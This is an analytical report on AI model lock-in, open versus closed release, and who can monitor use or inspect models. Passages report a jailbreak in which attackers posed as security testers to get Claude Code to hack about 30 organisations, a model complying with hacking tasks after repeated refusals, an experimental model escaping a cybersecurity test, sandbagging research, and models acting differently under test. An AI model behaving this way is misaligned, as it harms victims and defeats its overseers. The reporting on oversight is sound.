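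That was premature. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and then changed one of the payoffs. Their game resembles a market in which two buyers and two sellers each choose one of two islands to trade on. A seller wants to be where the buyers are, but would rather not share them with the other seller. In one version, each player earned 9 points a round, after the entry fee, if all four chose the better island, and 7 if all four chose the worse one.

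Heggedal and Helland changed only the reward for a player who was on the worse island with both trading partners and no competitor, raising it from 8 points to 19. According to standard theory, this should have made no difference. If both buyers are on the worse island, a seller already does best by going there, so a larger reward does not change that choice. One seller also can't remain alone with both buyers, because the other seller would earn more by following.

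With the original payoffs, the better platform's share stayed above 80% after the eighth of 45 rounds, excluding rounds in which people had no choice. With the larger reward, its share was below 30% for the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland suggest that people repeat whatever has paid them well. A player who once had two trading partners to themselves on the worse platform was tempted to try it again, even though four people could not all succeed that way.

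Yet participants in the altered game were not locked in to the worse platform, and they hardly ever settled on it together. In the final contest they switched platforms from one round to the next 27% of the time, compared with 4% in the original game. Heggedal and Helland say explicitly that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes. They found that people may fail to agree on the better standard when there are large rewards for cornering part of the market.

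They did find that a head start had a lasting effect. When the worse platform came first, people were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the better one in the original game and 11 points less likely in the altered game, though the evidence from the original game was less certain. These results still contradict the earlier finding that a head start makes no lasting difference, and they suggest that an early lead can reduce the better option's share without deciding the winner.

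None of these experiments tested switching costs. Participants could switch platforms every round without retraining or rewriting anything, and they knew from the instructions how much they could earn on each one. The experiments therefore isolate one cause of lock-in, the fear that others won't follow, and suggest that this cause is weak when people can quickly try again. Typists and railways had far more to lose from a failed switch.

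People also don't always converge on one platform. Morgan, Hossain and Minor (2011) found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when one was plainly better, but that two platforms could coexist when they suited different tastes. The choice between open and hosted AI models is at least partly a matter of taste, since a hospital that must keep its records in-house has different needs from a student who wants a chatbot. The market may therefore stay divided between the two kinds of model.

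### What prolonged lock-in and what ended it

How long a lock-in lasts seems to depend heavily on how often people have to choose again. Buyers replaced software every three years or so, and a better product usually took the lead within two replacement cycles. Railway track lasts far longer, and a typist's skill can last a working lifetime. New typists could in principle choose another layout, but they had to work in offices full of QWERTY machines. Because typists of different ages overlapped, they were never all free to choose at the same time.

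Compatibility shortened several contests. Tellis and colleagues suggest that being able to read Lotus files helped Excel overtake Lotus, and that Windows gained from running DOS programs. The effect depends on who provides the compatibility. Excel was a challenger taking customers from the leader, while Windows helped Microsoft move its existing customers to a new generation of its own software. Workarounds can also prolong a split by making it easier to tolerate, as they did on the railways.

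Where compatibility was impossible, someone had to organise a joint move. The southern railways managed it because a limited number of companies controlled the track and each expected to benefit. No organisation had similar control over typists. David points out that employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. The wartime Navy, rather than an ordinary business, ran the retraining experiment.

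For AI, this suggests that the main source of lock-in is more likely to be engineers' skills, companies' internal systems and government rules than the models themselves. Developers replace models within months, so a leading model has less time to become entrenched than Lotus had. Skills, systems and rules change more slowly, which makes them more like the typist's training than the typewriter.

### Open standards against proprietary ones

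Few of these contests set an open standard against a proprietary one, and none matches the choice between downloadable weights and a hosted service. The closest comparisons are these:

| Contest | More open side | More tightly held side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards | QWERTY, which any manufacturer could adopt | Dvorak, under patent | QWERTY kept its lead |
| Video recorders | VHS, proprietary but made by many firms | Betamax, proprietary with fewer backers | VHS overtook Betamax in about two years |
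| Video discs | DVD, which many firms made under licence | DIVX, controlled by one retailer and its partners | DIVX closed in under two years |
| Desktop operating systems | Linux, open source | Windows, proprietary | Windows kept its lead |

Railway gauges don't fit the table, because nobody owned either gauge.

The more open side won three times out of four, but four hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule. Many manufacturers could build each of the winners (QWERTY typewriters, VHS recorders, DVD players and Windows computers), but that is a narrower trait than openness. A product could win without letting customers alter it, as Windows did. Only Linux offered that freedom in the way that open weights do, and it was not enough to win the desktop market. Linux did far better where buyers employed their own engineers and had less need of ordinary office programs. By 2017 it ran all 500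 of the world's fastest supercomputers. This mixed record suggests that neither open nor hosted AI has to win overall.

Almost all of this research measures results by what buyers gained. Magazine reviewers scored software on qualities such as speed and ease of use, and the experiments included no outsiders whom a bad choice could hurt. None of it measured whether anyone could detect misuse or withdraw a dangerous product. What buyers want can conflict with oversight. DIVX's central connection would appeal to someone who wanted to supervise how people used a product, but it was part of what put customers off.

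So a finding that better products usually win is only partly reassuring. If users prefer models that nobody monitors, they will switch to those models sooner in a flexible market.

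## Is AI locking in to open or closed models?

Users do not seem to be locked in to either open or closed models so far. Lock-in could develop separately around a family of models, such as Meta's Llama, around one country's models, or around open or closed release. The leading family of open models has changed twice since 2023. Chinese open models have led American ones since 2025, but they have also scored better, which may explain their lead without lock-in. Closed models still earn most of the money, although the open share of usage has both fallen and risen sharply. The clearest lock-in is to Nvidia's chips and software, which developers of both open and closed models use.

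### Model families

Many people who fine-tune an open model name the original model when they post the result on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses these records to work out which families new derivative models came from. In December 2023, 57% came from models by the French company Mistral. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. The share from Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

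Mistral and Meta each lost their lead much faster than the average software leader that Tellis and colleagues studied, which lasted 3.8 years. Qwen's lead is larger and could be a sign of tipping. From May 2025 to March 2026, at least 40% of new derivatives came from Qwen models. By the end of that period, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times, about twice as often as Llama models.

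But Qwen leads mainly among small models, which are cheap to fine-tune and run. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. A survey of 400 American business decision-makers, commissioned by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in September 2026, found that Qwen received only 3% of their companies' spending on open models, while Moonshot's Kimi received 61% (观察者网, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*, 2026). If Qwen has tipped any market, it is the market for small models that people adapt themselves.

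A company that loses its lead in open models can keep some of the developers who build on its models. Meta released few open models in the year to March 2026, yet about a tenth of new derivatives were still based on its Llama models.

### Chinese and American models

Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026, and 723 million of American ones. European models led at first because of Mistral, American models led after Meta released Llama 3, and Chinese models moved ahead in summer 2025.

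The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chinese models took the lead in downloads about eight months later. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small advantage in quality can lead to a large advantage in adoption, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best available. If so, the Chinese lead in downloads comes from quality rather than path dependence, and better American models could end it. Nobody can test this until an American open model is clearly ahead in quality again.

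Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found a much narrower Chinese lead using a broader count, which covered 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. More than half of the downloads were of models posted by individuals or by online groups with no single home country. Some of these groups mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them, so part of their share comes from models that the big companies originally built.

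The longer record also shows early leaders losing their lead. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all market shares. The index is 1 if one developer has the whole market and 0.1 if ten developers share it equally. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell as hobbyists began adapting Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Longpre and colleagues see this as a cycle in which a new technology spreads the market across more developers, and then new leaders concentrate it again. The five years of data contain only one such cycle, so it may not repeat.

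The share of downloads going to models with public training data fell every year, from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, whoever was in the lead. Open models are therefore becoming less open and harder for outsiders to check. This looks more like the result of a shared commercial incentive than lock-in, since any developer could publish its data with its next model.

Scientists' choices suggest that countries could settle on different models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used in their work, not just mentioned. Papers that used only one model family best show what researchers prefer. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when open-weight families reached 44.0%. GPT's early lead did not last long, even in published papers, which lag behind current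 practice.

Researchers seem to have chosen particular models rather than openness itself. Chinese model families made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in 2026. Dunivin estimates that, in the same field and at the same date, a paper with a lead author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% for a paper with no evident link to China. If researchers in China valued openness for its own sake, they should also have used non-Chinese open models more often, but they used them slightly less often (15.0% against 18.5%). The data do not show whether language, price, access or colleagues' habits explain the difference, and only colleagues' habits would amount to path dependence.

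### What download counts leave out

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated tests. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, have set up tests that repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anybody uses. To reduce this kind of noise, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

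Download counts can also be far too low, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, but large models account for much more of the hosted use. In January 2026, a new model from the Chinese company Xiaomi handled 27% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand could see on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, but it was not comparably popular on Hugging Face.

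Nobody can download a closed model, so these counts cannot show which form of release is ahead. That takes data on usage and spending.

### Shares of usage and spending

Hosts bill by the token, a word or part of a word. Some of the best public data on tokens come from gateways such as OpenRouter, which give customers access to many models through one account. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter when it handled just under 1% of the market, and the investor Tunguz published a later figure. The cloud company Vercel publishes monthly data on its own gateway, including *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported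 the August figure.

| Source | Customers | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | – |
| Vercel | Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Kitson | Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | – |
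| 观察者网 | American companies (Menlo survey) | September 2026 | 19% | about 4% |

The last spending figure is calculated from the survey's average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones.

The shares differ so much partly because the sources cover different customers. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to use open models. Large companies often buy closed models directly from the developer, while others run open models on their own machines, and neither group appears in gateway data. Tunguz counted only the models he could classify, and noted that each new release sets off a burst of testing. Vercel's June and July shares cover only four Chinese developers that host their own models, so they leave out open models from everyone else. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all of these numbers "incredibly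 imprecise".

Changes in usage are more informative than the levels. On Vercel's gateway, open models went from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 56% in August. In Menlo's surveys, the open share fell from 19% to 11% in one year, according to Aigazine's *Enterprise AI market hits $37B as Meta's Llama slips*, and rose back to 19% the next. The market had not tipped to open or closed models, because use of both was growing fast. In the year to September 2026, open-model tokens were up 22.5 times and closed-model tokens were up 12.1 times.

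This growth comes from a minority of companies. In June 2026, about one in eight of Vercel's large business customers used an open model in a working product. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), the payments company Ramp found that 6.1% of its customers that buy AI paid in July for platforms that host open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

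Spending has moved much less. In July, Anthropic alone received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway, measured at list prices, for 30% of the tokens. According to Vercel, companies decide how capable a model a task needs, then look for the cheapest one at that level. They send high-volume, low-risk work to cheap open models and pay more for tasks where mistakes matter more. The open share of spending more than doubled in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and its Chinese rival Z.ai released GLM-5.2, both of which suit longer and harder tasks. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek's. If companies had been locked in to closed models, better open ones should not have gained this spending so quickly.

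### Why users paid more for closed models

In Nagle and Yue's data from 2025, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and cost about a sixth as much, but earned only 4% of the revenue. One version of Qwen beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test, by 75% to 67%, at less than a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

After adjusting for differences in price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models had 63% to 88% less usage than closed ones, although the gap was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. They also estimated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if customers had always switched to an open model that was both cheaper and better, where one existed. If OpenRouter's customers were typical, which is a strong assumption, this would have saved the whole market $24.8 billion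 in 2025.

The study does not establish why people paid more. Closed models might be better in ways that tests miss, such as reliability. Customers might want an established company they can hold responsible, distrust Chinese developers or simply not know about the alternatives. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors. They also list switching costs as a possible reason, but they tested none of these explanations.

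Switching costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenRouter's purpose is to make switching easy. Customers could also have made some of the same savings by moving to newer closed models, which suggests they were slow to leave particular models, whether open or closed. If Tunguz's figure is roughly right, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from a fifth to more than two-thirds within about a year, so whatever held them back in 2025 did not keep their usage low for long. The growth may have come from existing customers switching or from new ones arriving.

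### How far open models trail closed ones

A company that needs the most capable model still has to use a closed one, and this alone could explain much of the difference in spending. How far open models lag behind closed ones also determines how long defenders have before anyone can run a model with today's most dangerous capabilities without a host's safeguards.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

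In one of two sets of tests, AISI had two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, attempt 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

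The other tests used simulated computer networks, where a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One network had about 20 machines and required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even at release.

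The open models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token network attack | about $85 | $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |
| One separate task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

For the separate tasks, AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, using only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its own costs may have differed. Safeguards were a minor obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when the request was repeated a few times.

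AISI gives less weight to the network results because it had fewer networks than separate tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, the true lag may be slightly shorter. On the other hand, two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched the models from before those jumps, so its results cannot show how soon an open model would equal the April ones.

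Open models appear to lag by a similar amount in other abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, based on many tests combined. Nagle and Yue found that the time open models took to catch up on the science test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025. If closed developers' larger revenues were giving them a self-reinforcing advantage, the lag should have grown. Instead it has shrunk, although closed models have stayed ahead.

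### What it costs to switch

Switching models can take as little as a one-line change on Vercel's gateway, according to the company, and customers there switch often. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. In July, 81% of tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* also reports that high-volume applications use more than 30 models on average. Customers who use this many models have little lock-in at the level of the programming interface.

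Vercel's customers are not typical, however, because Vercel sells easy switching between models. Other companies may have more testing and adjustment to redo. This work is equally necessary when moving between two closed models, so it favours whichever model a company already uses.

Fine-tuning a model ties developers to it more firmly. Someone who has fine-tuned Llama usually has to repeat the training to get the same result from Qwen. Moving to a closed model could be harder still, because its developer decides how far customers can alter it. Even so, new derivatives shifted from Llama to Qwen within about two years, though the data do not show whether Llama's users switched or newcomers chose Qwen. Few companies are tied in this way. In Menlo's survey, only 10% of AI developers did further training on a model in 2026, up from 6% in 2025. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools,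 is one company that has done so, using a Chinese open model.

Agent software may be harder to move to a different model. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and a replacement model that handles one step differently can make later steps fail. New open models have still won some of this work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for long agent tasks on 16 July 2026, and by the end of the month it was the eighth most used model on Vercel's gateway. But Vercel found that most of this use was new demand, which didn't involve switching from another model, so K3's success is weak evidence of how hard it is to move an existing agent. Anthropic took more than 80% of spending on coding agents. Lock-in to closed models would be most likely to develop in this kind of work, but Anthropic's share could also be this high because its models are better at it.

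Developers' lock-in to Nvidia's CUDA is well established, but it applies to open and closed models alike. Buying chips could tie a company to open models, since it would have less use for the chips if it switched to a closed model hosted by another company. Most companies can avoid this by renting instead of buying. In 2025, for example, OpenRouter's customers could choose between 16 hosts for a single DeepSeek model.

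Staff skills also change slowly, and they seem to be scarce. In Menlo's survey, 91% of the developers who did further training relied on outside partners. A shortage of engineers who can run large models gives companies a reason to use hosted services, but these can offer open models as well as closed ones. The shortage is therefore more likely to lock companies in to hosting than to closed models, and hosting keeps monitoring possible.

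### Developers that changed course

Developers have moved between open and closed releases even more freely than users have. After years of closed releases, OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss and still found users quickly. By the spring of 2026, people were downloading its few open models more often each month than Mistral's entire range. The larger gpt-oss model had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as any other model in its size class.

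Meta moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, but has since partly returned to open releases. In October 2026 it released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, which is also closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

This freedom makes the open share fragile, because users can choose an open model only if a developer has published one. In Menlo's survey, Chinese companies received 89% of American companies' spending on open models, and most of that went to Moonshot. Customers can leave quickly when a supplier falls behind, as they did with Llama. In January 2025 it handled 37% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand could see on OpenRouter, but by August no Llama model was among the ten most used. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals kept their next models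 closed, companies could keep running Kimi K3 indefinitely, but many would probably switch to a newer model within a year.

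## Who can watch how a model is used, and who can inspect the model?

Companies can still switch fairly easily between open and closed models, and each switch changes who can see how they use AI. The host of a closed model can watch every request, but outsiders can examine the model's inner workings only if the developer lets them. Anyone with enough hardware can examine an open-weight model, but nobody can watch all of its use. Only the developer of a closed model can both examine the model and watch all of its use, and it decides how much to share.

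### How a host watches for misuse

A request to a hosted model is tied to an account, a payment method and an internet address. The host can log the request and the model's reply, usually for a limited time. It can also run classifiers, smaller programs trained to recognise content such as instructions for making a weapon. A classifier can block a reply or flag the conversation for a person to read. Investigators can then look for other accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or a pattern of requests, and ban them all. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hosts can also check who their customers are, because they control the interface that everyone has to use.

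Linking accounts matters because misuse is rare and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of a million requests are malicious, and that a classifier flags 95 of them along with 0.1% of the innocent requests, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct. If all the malicious requests came from one account, that account's 95 flags would stand out. If they came from 100 accounts, each would have about one flag, the same as an innocent customer who had made 1,000 requests.

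Anthropic described an example of this kind of monitoring in November 2025. Two months earlier, its staff had noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Over ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims, but the group broke into a few of its targets before Anthropic stopped it.

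People can spread their requests across thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through IP addresses and other details attached to the requests, but only after the accounts had collected millions of replies.

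### What hosts miss

OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered approved business customers "zero data retention", which means the host doesn't store their requests and replies after processing them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The host can still run a classifier while the model is answering, but if investigators later discover a new kind of misuse, they can't search those customers' old conversations for it.

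Each host also sees only its own traffic. If someone plans a fraud with one company's model and writes the emails with another's, each company sees only part of the evidence.

The public depends on developers to look for misuse and to report what they find. Both Anthropic cases became public because Anthropic chose to publish them. Outsiders cannot count the campaigns that a host missed, or those it found but did not report.

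Monitoring customers also reveals nothing about what a developer's own models do inside the company. The attack that Hugging Face investigated using a Chinese open model came from an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test, with no customer involved, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. Outsiders can learn whether a company's monitors cover all of that use only if the company gives them access.

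### What remains visible after a download

Most people who use the largest open models still reach them through a hosting company. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, concludes that these companies may be able to monitor use much as the original developer could.

Each host of an open model can monitor only its own users. A person banned by one host can try another, which will have to detect the misuse for itself unless the hosts share information about the people they ban. A host that advertises privacy might prefer not to monitor its users.

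Small models can run without a hosting company. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies can't monitor their use. Hugging Face still records the download, but not how the model is used afterwards.

Researchers can also scan the internet for computers whose owners have left a model open to strangers, often by accident. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding 175,000 such machines running Ollama, in 130 countries, over 293 days. Almost half offered models that could use outside tools, for example to run code. A scan shows which models a machine offers, but not what its owner asks them. It also misses every machine that accepts only local connections, which is Ollama's default setting, so it can find careless owners, but a criminal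 could easily hide from it.

Much of the other evidence of misuse comes from its results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research showing that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Investigators can learn this from the images and the modified models that people share, without seeing anyone's requests. But this evidence appears only after the harm, and some kinds of misuse leave much less of it. A fraudulent email, for example, may contain no sign of which model wrote it, or even that a model wrote it.

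### Tracing a model's origin

An investigator who finds a suspicious model on a seized computer may want to know which model it came from and how someone has altered it.

A developer can make a model easier to identify by adding a watermark, which is a hidden pattern. Some watermarks subtly influence the model's choice of words as it writes. Anyone who runs the weights can switch these off, because they are part of the software around the model. Others are harder to remove because they are part of the weights. For example, a developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Even so, ordinary changes such as compressing a model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another can make many current watermarks undetectable.

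Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other or whether their developers trained them independently. It doesn't need the developer's help. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but by 2025, checking a new upload against every public model on Hugging Face would have taken more than two million comparisons. Thousands more models may be added each day.

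Some relationships between models are also hard to detect. A merged model can have several parents, while most methods look for one. A model trained on another model's answers may behave like that model without being built from its weights. Anthropic accused the three Chinese developers of trying to do this with Claude. Someone can also alter a model to disguise its origin. Most methods need the suspect model's weights, which its owner may keep private.

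*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. The researchers think the main barrier will be getting the platforms that distribute models to adopt them. Developers do not seem to be preparing for this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of any tracing method, though a developer could use one without announcing it.

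Better tracing would help researchers see which models spread and help developers enforce their licences. It would do less to catch criminals, because it identifies only the model's family, and thousands of people may have downloaded the same model.

### What researchers need the weights for

Anyone with an account can question a closed model and study its answers. Researchers need more access than that to see what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, test how it would behave after someone altered it, or repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

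DeepSeek R1 gave outsiders all of these options in a model close to the best of its time. Goodfire, an American company that studies the internal workings of models, was one of the groups that used it for research. A developer's staff can do similar work on a closed model, but other scientists can't repeat it.

Some safety questions are hard to answer from a model's replies alone, such as whether it is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do. Researchers at the British institute studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained several models to underperform, and another tried to pick them out from models that had not been trained this way. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising.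 Training revealed hidden ability best, and a single correct example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so it could lead to false accusations.

Access to the weights also lets researchers measure how dangerous a model could become if other people modified it. The UK AI Security Institute counts audits with full access to a model among the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, because an auditor who can only send requests can't test what happens when a user retrains the model. The other technique is filtering harmful text out of the training data. The institute tested filtering with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, in an experiment that required the researchers to be free to attack their own models. It found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective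 at resisting malicious retraining as defences added after training.

Closed developers tend to be more cautious about research on attack than on defence. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study how to defend computers, but that academics who study offensive abilities have a much harder time getting it. Academics who can't get access can use open models instead.

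Published weights don't show how the model was tested, what went wrong during training or how the developer's staff responded. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a researcher may need to compare test results with records of real use, which only hosts have.

### The access that closed developers grant

Outsiders were testing closed models well before the current arrangements. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking, deception and the ability to work for long periods without help, among other things. Apollo Research objects that testing a model shortly before release comes too late to catch dangers that arise earlier in development.

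In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

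OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed during its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication.

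Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of the agreements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
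| What the company can have removed | Preset categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Any non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to use what employees say | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

All three organisations can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people other than the company's executives will see findings that the public can't.

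Goodfire's role is more like a consultant's. It will examine the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some of its findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more later, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

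### How much the public learns from embedded evaluators

On 5 November 2026, METR published two assessments of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They show both what deep access can achieve and how little of the resulting evidence may reach the public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from these documents, a broader right than it had under the October terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

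A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it, saying that it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and had estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Members of Parliament can read these conclusions but have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence.

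METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. An outsider with only the published report would have struggled to make that criticism with confidence.

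Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't send its regulator away. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These objections make a persuasive case that METR lacks the power to stop anything, but they don't show that its findings are wrong or useless.

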